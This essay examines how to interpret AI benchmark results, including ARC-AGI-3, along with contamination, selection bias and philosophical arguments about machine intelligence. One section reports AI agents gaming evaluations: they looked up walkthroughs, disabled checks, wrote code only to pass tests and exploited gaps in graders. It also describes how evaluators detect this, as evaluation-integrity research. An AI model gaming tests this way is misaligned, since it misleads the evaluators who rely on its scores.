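A result from August 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such cases. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent AVO, running on Claude Opus 5, had scored 100 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had previously used AVO for engineering, including a seven-day run in which it tried more than 500 ways to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it stalls. For the games, NVIDIA gave the agent each screen as a grid of text but didn't tell it the rules or goals.

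NVIDIA's announcement compares two ARC-AGI-3 scores that come from different games. The headline gives AVO's score as 100 per cent, and the subtitle gives a 30 per cent baseline for Opus 5 alone. AVO played the public set, while ARC Prize measured Opus 5's 30.16 per cent on its semi-private set, which is harder. The two runs also used different reasoning settings. Further down, NVIDIA acknowledges that the difference between the scores doesn't measure AVO's contribution and that AVO hasn't taken the private tests. According to an editor's note, NVIDIA changed the wording to distinguish the public set more precisely, but the headline still doesn't mention it.

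ARC Prize's rules exclude the result from its official leaderboard because nobody can ensure that designers haven't used the public games in their work. NVIDIA can fairly answer the charge that the whole agent was tailor-made, since AVO came from a different field and NVIDIA deliberately avoided adding a component made for ARC-AGI-3. However, some lessons from the benchmark did influence the design, because NVIDIA borrowed parts of the game interface from VISTA, an earlier harness that had already completed the public set.

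Solutions were also easy to find, since ARC Prize had published 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games. NVIDIA doesn't say whether AVO could search the web while it played. Nothing in its account suggests that AVO looked up solutions, but readers can't rule that out when the games are public.

Other teams obtained nearly the same score. Strands Agents reported 99.95 per cent with Opus 5 and published its code. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported 100 per cent for an agent with GPT-5.6 and 96.42 per cent for one with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model that had learned from manuals GPT-5.6 wrote about the games. The weaker model could therefore score almost as well without making the discoveries that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

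NVIDIA's result is good evidence that a general coding agent with a good memory can complete these 25 games. It is much weaker evidence that AVO would do well on games that nobody on the team had seen. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the semi-private games in September makes that more plausible, but Astra is a different model. ARC Prize could settle the question by running AVO on its private games, which it currently shares with very few partners.

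### Looking up answers and fooling the scorer

An agent with web access and a command line can also cheat without help from its developer. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating. *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

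In security exercises, NIST found that some models looked up walkthroughs on the internet, and others crashed a server with a crude attack instead of exploiting the weakness they were supposed to find. On coding tests, models looked up newer versions of the code, switched off checks or added code that served only to pass the tests. A person wouldn't call all of this dishonest, because programmers often should look up a newer version. But these shortcuts make the score a poor measure of whether the agent could have solved the problem itself.

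A test can have many such gaps without its makers noticing. CORE-Bench Hard gives agents the code and data from a published study and asks them to reproduce its results. Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs after scores had come close to the maximum, and found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks and errors in 15. In some tasks, the agent could read the answer from a file already there. Earlier agents had not got far enough to reveal many of these problems.

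But the shortcuts don't explain the high scores. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected the benchmark and added ten tasks, the best agent still solved all 39. The leading agents also scored near the maximum on 19 more tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original benchmark largely left out. A shortcut is therefore a reason to run a cleaner test, which may confirm the original result.

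Some researchers now look for these gaps before agents find them. R&D World reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied agents that exploit a benchmark's harness, and that the team's lead researcher has published BenchJack, a program that scans benchmarks for such weaknesses.

### How a designer can mislead

Designers can also make a model look worse than it is, even by accident. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks. On one attempt, it fails about 500 of them. A designer who keeps only those 500 can announce a benchmark on which the model scores zero. If someone tests the unchanged model again, it passes about 250 of the 500, and its score rises to about 50 per cent.

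This is the main danger of adversarial selection. A stricter designer might keep only tasks that the model fails five times in a row, which leaves about

1,000 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31 tasks

The extra failures made the benchmark smaller but not harder, because the model still has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of these tasks on the next attempt.

Repeated failures are useful when the original collection also contains tasks that the model really can't do. Suppose that the designer adds 100 such tasks to the 1,000:

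| Failures in a row required | Tasks with a 50% chance that remain | Impossible tasks that remain | Expected score on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 42% |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 28% |
| 5 | 31 | 100 | 12% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.5% |

The distortion is even greater if the designer also selects for human success. If a person and a model each have a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the 1,000 tasks, the person will pass and the model will fail about 250 of them. On those 250, the recorded scores are 100 per cent for the person and zero for the model, although the two are equally good. The remedy is to discard the results used for selection, test both again and publish only the new scores.

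Choosing tasks because one model failed them also distorts comparisons between models. An equally good model that was not used to choose the tasks would score about 50 per cent and look like a breakthrough. If scores rise after such a benchmark is launched, the rise may therefore reflect luck in the original selection as well as progress.

Repairing a benchmark can bias it in agents' favor. In their last check of the 24 tasks from other fields, Nadgir and colleagues examined the ones that agents had failed and removed five as faulty, leaving the final 19. Faulty tasks should be removed, but checking only the failures misses tasks that wrongly let an agent pass. The bias is probably modest here, because earlier rounds had also checked successful runs.

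### What the defences cost

The most obvious protection is to keep the test secret. ARC Prize follows the principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be. Private items prevent agents from memorising or looking up answers. Official testing removes the differences in prompts and data that make self-reported scores hard to compare. But secrecy is never complete when testing a commercial model, because the tester has to send the items to the developer's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that its semi-private puzzles could leak this way.

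Keeping test items secret makes results harder for outsiders to check. According to a Stanford database's entry on *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes per-game results only for the 25 public games. Outsiders see only total scores for the other 110, so they can't tell whether a model failed because a game was faulty. Researchers found the 15 errors in CORE-Bench because they could read what the agents had done. Private items also don't stop a developer from training a model on generated puzzles of the same type.

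Test items written after a model was trained can't have been in its training data, but writing them takes time and money. In a podcast published by Epoch AI, benchmark developers discussed what to do when a test costs millions of dollars and AI systems may master it before it is finished. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, suggested trying out a small sample before building the rest.

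New items also make it harder to compare results over time, since they may be easier or harder than the old ones. A tester can partly correct for this by giving both sets to the same people and an older model. Items generated by a program are much cheaper to produce, but if the program is public, developers can use it to make practice items for their models.

ARC Prize has countered such practice partly by making less of its test public. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one. This protects the test better but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the private games measure what ARC Prize says they do.

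Unfamiliar interactive tasks seem harder to memorise because each situation depends on what the agent has just done. The replay program shows that this isn't enough protection when a public game always starts and responds in the same way. Changing the starting position would stop a simple replay from working, but a manual that explains the rules would still help. Interactive tests also lose some validity because an agent may fail only for lack of memory, as GPT-5.6 Sol partly did. They are also expensive, which discourages the repeated runs needed to show that an agent fails reliably.

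Limits on attempts make blind trial and error less effective. DiG-bench, for example, gives players few lives and a limited number of steps per level. Limiting official runs prevents developers from reporting only their luckiest result. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50 per cent on a test with 100 independent items. Its score will typically vary by about five points, and the best of ten runs will average about 58 per cent. Counting only the first run removes this advantage, but a single run is less precise than an average of ten. Strict limits within a task can also cut off an agent that learns slowly but would eventually succeed.

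A doubter can guard against selection and changing standards by registering a prediction. The doubter should specify the test, the kind of agent, the permitted harnesses, the passing score, a date, and what they will conclude from a pass. They can keep the test items private by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file containing the items. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

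Registration can also make a test less valid, because the chosen conditions may be outdated by the time the test is run. An agent released a year later may use tools that the predictor didn't anticipate. Someone who registers twenty predictions can later mention only the three that came true, so it is better to list them all publicly. Failed predictions are also informative, such as Lenthall-Cleary's doubtful forecast for Starburst.

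None of these measures prevents an agent from cheating during the test. To detect cheating, NIST (2025) has three different AI models read each log and rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that the agent cheated, then counts the cases where the average is at least 5. Nadgir and colleagues warn that such checks find only the behaviour that testers have told the reviewing models to look for, and that people still need to verify the results. Logs from a private test usually have to stay private too, because they would reveal the items.

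### Does publishing a failure spoil the test?

Developers sometimes learn about a test only because somebody publishes a model's failure on it. Sotala (2025) argues in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* that such a failure can be strong evidence against a model's general intelligence, but a later success on the same task "will provide zero evidence" for it.

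One of his examples is a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. The task is to find the fewest moves needed to reach a target arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made impossible moves, and pieces disappeared from its description of the board. GPT-4.5 claimed that the minimum was 30 moves. The pieces are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, so any solution needs at least 15 moves, and an online solver found a 15-move solution.

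Sotala thought that training language models to solve this puzzle would be trivial. He was worried because all their other training hadn't already enabled them to solve it, which suggested that they would also struggle with other new problems nobody had trained them on. If a developer reads about the puzzle and trains a model to solve it, the puzzle no longer tests how well that model handles new problems.

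When Sotala began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable search method, then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. It therefore seems that Claude failed with the original prompt because it didn't apply a method it knew. According to a commenter, OpenAI's later o3 solved the puzzle from the original prompt by writing a search program. That is a useful general method, and choosing it unprompted is part of what Sotala had found missing.

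How much a later success proves depends on how likely a narrow repair is. Suppose that a model that copes badly with new problems would pass an unpublished puzzle 10 per cent of the time, and one that copes well would pass it 80 per cent of the time. A pass is then eight times as likely from the better model. Now let r be the chance that the developer has repaired this particular failure, and assume that a repair guarantees a pass. The ratio becomes

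(r + (1 − r) × 0.8) ÷ (r + (1 − r) × 0.1)

If r is 90 per cent, the ratio is 1.08, and the pass is almost worthless as evidence. If r is 10 per cent, the ratio is 4.3, and the pass is still substantial evidence. The worse model is 4.5 times as likely to fail as the better one for any r below 100 per cent, because no repaired model fails.

Sotala is therefore right that publishing a test weakens the evidence from a success more than the evidence from a failure, but calling a success "zero evidence" is too strong unless developers are certain to have fixed how their models answer that test. They were probably more likely to fix answers to the car-wash question, which spread widely on social media, than to a sliding puzzle in a forum essay.

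One objection to this reasoning is that it can make a doubter's claim impossible to refute. If doubters count every failure against the models and dismiss every later success as a repair, they only need to keep finding new puzzles. With thousands to try, someone will find one that even a very capable system fails.

Sotala avoided the worst form of this problem by saying he would change his mind if making models larger again improved their generalisation as fast as it once had. But he didn't specify how to measure that improvement, so two people could disagree about whether it had happened. One commenter suggested the clearer test of whether the failures would last until late 2025. After discussion with commenters, Sotala also lowered his confidence that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture from about 70 per cent to at most 30 per cent.

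A doubter could do better by writing, say, sixty puzzles of the same type, checking that most people can solve them, and publishing one along with a hash of the rest. If the next model solves the published puzzle but fails most of the withheld ones, the developer probably made a narrow fix for the published one. If the model solves the withheld puzzles too, the doubter should accept that it has learned to solve puzzles of that type.

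## What does a failure or a pass prove?

Even if testers keep the puzzles secret and measure human performance properly, an agent's failure shows only that it fails puzzles of that type. Concluding that the agent isn't intelligent requires a further inference, as does concluding from a perfect score that it is. The strength of either inference depends on what "intelligent" means and on how often an intelligent machine would fail the test anyway.

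### General intelligence as the absence of a gap

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, gave Scientific American a working definition under which general intelligence has not arrived while people can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. One such problem is enough to rule out general intelligence, whatever else a system can do. Kamradt granted that some models could pass any graduate-level exam, and called this "spiky intelligence". In September 2026, ARC Prize still said its tests aim to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence.

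A pass proves much less than a failure, because it removes only one of the possible gaps. ARC Prize could therefore call GPT-6 Astra a milestone and still decline to call it general intelligence. Turing, by contrast, took success in his game seriously and thought a machine might fail it for reasons unrelated to thinking.

Under this definition, the gap between people and machines depends partly on how hard testers look for it. Testers who run out of ideas or money will stop finding gaps whether or not any remain, and if they never run out, machines may never count as generally intelligent, however capable they become. The definition also favors human skills. If the same rule measured people against machines, people would lack general intelligence because they can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

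### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect failures of this kind even from very capable machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can turn this into a single scale without arbitrary choices. Suppose a person scores 80 at learning new games and 20 at recalling facts, while an agent scores 40 and 95. With equal weights, the agent wins by 67.5 to 50. If learning counts for four fifths of the total, the person wins by 68 to 51. They think that for any such formula, another about as plausible will give a very different result.

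On one view, an intelligence is "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met, because its structure and history differ from ours and it has no biological needs. Some abilities tend to occur together in people, so we are surprised when a system has one without the other, but we have little reason to expect the same combinations in a strange intelligence.

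Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a completely wrong label. Critics have taken such adversarial examples as proof that the program never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose experiments suggest that the programs are responding consistently to real patterns in the altered pictures that people can't see.

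The explanation makes both mistakes and successes weaker evidence about a program's intelligence. If a program recognises dogs partly by patterns that no person can see, its correct answers don't show that it has our concept of a dog. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the argument applies to successes as well as failures. A bizarre failure at one task, or a small range of tasks, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't show that the system has it.

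They also compare such failures to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people are stupid. The comparison is good up to a point, but someone who misjudges the lengths of two lines can measure them with a ruler and will accept the result. When OpenAI's o1 misread the coloured tiles in Wordle and blamed the feedback, it acted like a person who rejects the ruler's measurement. A failure is therefore more serious if it persists even when the agent can check its answer.

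ARC Prize's experience supports the view that people can't easily predict where machines will be weak. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected agents that solved a game to need many more actions than people. But on the harness that keeps its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, with leading models generally playing about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

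### How much one failure counts

The disagreement becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that unintelligent systems fail a certain test 90 per cent of the time and intelligent ones fail it 5 per cent of the time. The strength of a failure as evidence is the ratio of the two rates:

90% ÷ 5% = 18

A failure is therefore 18 times as likely if the system is unintelligent as if it is intelligent. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 95 per cent confident that it is unintelligent.

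The figure of 5 per cent probably comes from testing people, however. If an intelligent machine unlike us would fail the test half the time, the ratio is

90% ÷ 50% = 1.8

and the same person should be only 64 per cent confident. The table gives the strength of a pass as well, and adds a case in which practice on similar puzzles lets unintelligent systems pass 40 per cent of the time:

| Failure rate of intelligent machines | Failure rate of unintelligent machines | A failure favours "unintelligent" by | A pass favours "intelligent" by |
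|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 18 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |

A test's strangeness weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass. In the second row, a failure means little because capable machines often fail too, but a pass is still informative because incapable machines rarely succeed. Contamination and practice most weaken the evidence from a pass. In the last row, a pass and a failure are both almost useless as evidence.

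We can't tell from human pass rates which row applies. A survey of ten thousand people would give a precise human failure rate, but the calculation requires the failure rate of intelligent machines, and there is no agreed example of one to test. A tester could count how many agents that do well on many other demanding tasks fail this one. That would be useful, although a doubter could reply that those agents aren't intelligent either.

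Several failures can add up to strong evidence even if intelligent machines are strange. With the rates in the second row, five failures on five unrelated tests favour "unintelligent" by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, slightly more than one failure did in the first row. But if an agent fails all five for the same reason, such as seeing the screen badly, the five failures provide little more evidence than one.

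The tester also has to count the passes. Each pass in the second row favours "intelligent" by 5 to 1, so it cancels between two and three failures. For an agent that takes 20 unrelated tests, fails 15 and passes 5, the combined ratio is

1.8¹⁵ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 2.2

which is hardly evidence at all. Someone who published only the 15 failures would appear to have a case of several thousand to one. This is how a list of embarrassing mistakes can be accurate in every detail and still mislead.

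These rates are invented. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also object to the hypotheses, because they think general intelligence comes in many degrees along many dimensions. The calculation works better for a narrower hypothesis, such as that an agent can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. In spring 2026, the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 were good evidence that the leading models couldn't do this with the harness they had, but much weaker evidence about their intelligence as a whole.

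Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say how many failures, over how wide a range, would change their verdict on a system. Without some limit, a defender could excuse any failure by calling the system strange. Their own definition suggests a limit, because it counts a system that fails over a wide range of goals and environments as less generally intelligent, however strange it is. The importance of a failure therefore depends mainly on how many other tasks it would affect. Bad advice about car washes is a small problem if it comes from one memorised phrase, but a large one if it comes from the model's failure to keep track of a goal.

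### Performance and competence

A capable agent can also fail because of the conditions of the test, just as a tired person can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected the distinction between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). He called for "species-fair" comparisons, which try to remove superficial obstacles that affect only one side.

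GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning. OpenAI had suspected the test conditions because the low score didn't fit with Sol's results elsewhere. Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, and had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

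That mismatch justified an investigation, but it would not have been enough to dismiss the score. If machine intelligence is strange, a system might well beat a long commercial game and still be unable to learn a small abstract one. OpenAI's explanation became convincing because OpenAI identified a specific obstacle and showed that removing it raised the score. Anyone who claims that an agent has a hidden competence should be able to do the same, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by saying the agent would have passed under better conditions.

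Testers also disagree about which conditions are obstacles. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve its games even on the plain Standard harness, while OpenAI treats the loss of reasoning under that harness as an artificial handicap.

One way to tell whether help removes an obstacle or replaces the ability being tested is to give the same help to a system that clearly lacks the ability. Keeping a record of its past reasoning wouldn't help a program that presses keys at random, so by this standard, a model that improves when it keeps such a record already had some competence. A manual that explains the rules of each game would help almost any model that can read, so a high score with the manual shows little about whether the model could have discovered the rules.

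People's expectations can distort the comparison even when the conditions are fair. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study showing how a human point of reference can bias the interpretation of results. A second case study separates mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but the study indicates that they might not. Testers therefore can't assume that a machine has to solve a problem the way people do.

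### A machine that stores its answers

It is harder to say whether some ways of succeeding aren't intelligent at all. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically whatever anyone said to them, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

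Block's example, published in 1981, is a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit within the limit. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would do as well in Turing's game as an intelligent person, but it only looks things up. Any intelligence its answers display belongs to the programmers. Block concludes that this machine isn't intelligent, but he doesn't claim that only one kind of mechanism can be.

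In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but rejects Block's conclusion. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows this lack, so there is no need to appeal to its inner processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos a woman by reciting lines that a friend whispers to him. We don't credit the man with the poetry, because he is only repeating what he is told.

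Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the judge makes 30 remarks, each chosen from only 1,000 sensible ones. The machine would need a reply for each of 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gilestro concludes in *The Mimicry Trap* that any machine that could pass a demanding version of Turing's game would have to be doing something more interesting than looking up answers.

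Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, similarly argues that a language model can't have stored all the text it learned from. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up an estimated 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. He is careful not to conclude that the model understands the text, since a program that compresses files also exploits patterns in text without understanding it. A model can also still memorise particular test items.

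Block's argument matters in practice because a table of answers to a short fixed test is easy to make, even though a table of all conversations is impossible. ARC Prize's program that replays human moves through the public games is a small version of Block's machine. The more situations a test can produce, the less its designers need to worry about stored answers.

Researchers can look inside a model as well as test its behaviour. In one experiment that Gilestro describes, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the current state of the board from the model's internal activity, though nobody had shown it a board. This is evidence against the idea that the model had merely learned which moves often follow which. It doesn't show that the model understands the game as a player does, because tracking the board helps predict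 the next move.

### Why unhumanlike errors matter

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes strange errors more seriously than Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she points out that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for current AI. Someone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can almost certainly solve a school problem that includes an irrelevant detail, but several language models did much worse on school problems that included one.

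When we test people, we assume that someone who does well on a few tasks will probably do well on related ones. A learner who parks, turns and stops at lights during a half-hour driving test will probably cope with a roundabout that wasn't on the route, so we grant a licence after seeing a small sample of their driving. Tests designed for people also assume that nobody has memorised large parts of the internet, which isn't a safe assumption about a language model.

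Mitchell adds that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. In a 2018 study, a network was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. Rulers had appeared more often in the training pictures of malignant lesions. The network's accuracy in the study would therefore have been a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic that always or never included rulers in its photographs.

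Mitchell concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have are unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would agree, but they and Mitchell differ over whether being unlike us makes a system less intelligent. Her examples suggest that it sometimes does. Irrelevant details occur in nearly every real problem, so a system easily misled by them will fail in many environments, including ones that matter to it and not only to us. A person with a blind spot for one type of picture, by contrast, can still be reliable almost everywhere else. Mitchell's argument is weaker against the newest models because the studies she cites tested older ones.

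*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* explains the unevenness differently. People have built jobs, tools and institutions around human abilities for thousands of years, but around language-model agents for only about two years. In a world built for agents, people might be the ones with odd gaps in their abilities. An agent that fails in a job designed for a person may therefore lack suitable tools more than a "core of generality".

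One critic replied that people can build a one-gigawatt power plant without language models, but language models need people to build one, and that this would be true however the economy was organised. The essay's author expected a team of agents to fail at this task mostly because they see badly, make poor use of new tools and get stuck repeating actions that don't work. The author thought better software around the model could greatly reduce these problems.

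That explanation fits poor eyesight well but fits repeating a useless action less well, because a general intelligence whose surroundings don't suit it should notice when something isn't working and try something else. If people have to design a special harness to prevent the repetition, they deserve part of the credit for a pass.

### The mimicry trap

Sceptics can also go wrong by refusing to count any success as evidence, which Gilestro calls the mimicry trap. A sceptic starts out convinced that a certain kind of being can't have an ability. When the being does something that would be evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic calls it imitation and keeps the original conviction.

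Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772 printers refused to believe she had written it, and eighteen prominent citizens questioned her before vouching for her authorship. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley "but it could not produce a poet". Jefferson didn't point to any fault in her verse that better verse could have corrected. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in disputes about software.

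He proposes seven signs of the trap. Any one of the first three is enough by itself: the sceptic can't name any evidence that would change the verdict, says that an unobservable quality is missing, or reaches a conclusion that follows simply from what the being is. The other four can be reasonable in a single case and become suspicious only as a habit. They are holding machines to a standard that people don't have to meet, changing the criteria after a machine has met them, dismissing a result because of the mechanism that produced it, and treating learning from data as a disqualification.

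In the practical version, which he calls the concession test, the sceptic has to say at what point they would admit that a steadily improving system was no longer just imitating. The answer has to describe a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and be fixed before the results are known.

If a sceptic's "real understanding" makes no difference to anything a system does or to anything researchers could find inside it, then every result is equally likely with or without it. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so no result gives the sceptic a reason to change his opinion. Gilestro doesn't object to unobservable things as such. Nobody can see an electron, but electrons lead us to expect particular measurements.

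Gilestro's demand for equal standards needs qualifying because the same score can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence of it in a machine. The simple program that did well on IQ tests showed this. Gilestro replies that people also learn from training data, and that we don't hold their education against them. That is true, but a person who has seen a few hundred similar problems must generalise much further than a model trained on millions.

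One of his examples shows how hard it can be to tell a fair objection from the trap. In a study by Loru and colleagues (2025), language models agreed with expert ratings of the reliability of news sources 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. But the researchers described the models' judgements as an illusion of knowledge based on associations between words. Gilestro sees a double standard, though the models may have read a lot about these outlets' reputations and partly recalled other people's judgements. A sceptic could avoid the trap by proposing a test with newly created outlets, which could settle the question.

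He also admits that his argument doesn't resolve several serious doubts. Someone may accept everything models have done and still think intelligence requires a connection between words and the world, or goals of one's own. He asks only that such people explain why the missing property belongs to intelligence rather than to something else, such as consciousness, and how anyone could detect it.

A doubter who names a two-sided test in advance passes the concession test easily, because anyone can run the named test and most people pass it. The doubter can still fall into the trap later by dropping the test as soon as an agent passes. Defenders of AI can fall into their own trap by blaming every failure on strangeness, the harness or a badly written question, so that no failure could ever count against an agent. Gilestro thinks we should now ask which failures would justify lowering our estimate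 of these systems, and defenders ought to answer that question in advance too.

### Have the goalposts moved?

Some people think that the whole field has been dropping its tests in this way. They argue that agents have already met the older meaning of artificial general intelligence. Around 2010, they say, the important word was "general", which distinguished a system that could handle many subjects from a program that could only play chess. A machine that could play chess and discuss the game would have qualified. Language models could do this by about 2021, but by then people had begun to expect general intelligence to do advanced mathematics or replace AI researchers.

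Such a shift has happened before. People once regarded mastery of chess as a summit of human intellect, but they lost interest in it as a measure of intelligence after computers mastered the game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of the field, that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore.

The reply is that the older definitions were either too vague to have been met or more demanding than this history suggests. Goertzel and Pennachin, who edited an early book on the subject in 2007, wrote that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. Their loose description included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, had proposed a testable standard for human-level AI, which was that machines could do most of the tasks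 people do for pay. He wanted to reach it with systems that could learn any of thousands of human jobs.

Language-model agents are clearly general compared with a chess program, and people who deny this forget how narrow earlier systems were. But critics are right that the idea of general intelligence included learning new things from early on, so ARC Prize didn't invent that requirement after language models had succeeded at other tests.

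Changing a test can also be reasonable because of what we learned from it. People used to assume that a machine able to pass a law exam or discuss philosophy could do most other intellectual work, since a person who can do those things usually can. That assumption turned out to be wrong. But a machine passing the old test isn't enough by itself to justify a new one. For the change to be fair, the doubter has to explain which assumption failed and say what would count as success on the new test.

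Nilsson proposed his standard before language models existed, so he can't have chosen it to exclude them. Agents don't appear to have met it, as they still leave many long office tasks incomplete. It is still a poor basis for a two-sided test, because no single person can do thousands of jobs. Most people can learn a new job, but that takes weeks or months, so a test of whether an agent can learn one as people do would have to last much longer than the office tasks in OSWorld 2.0.
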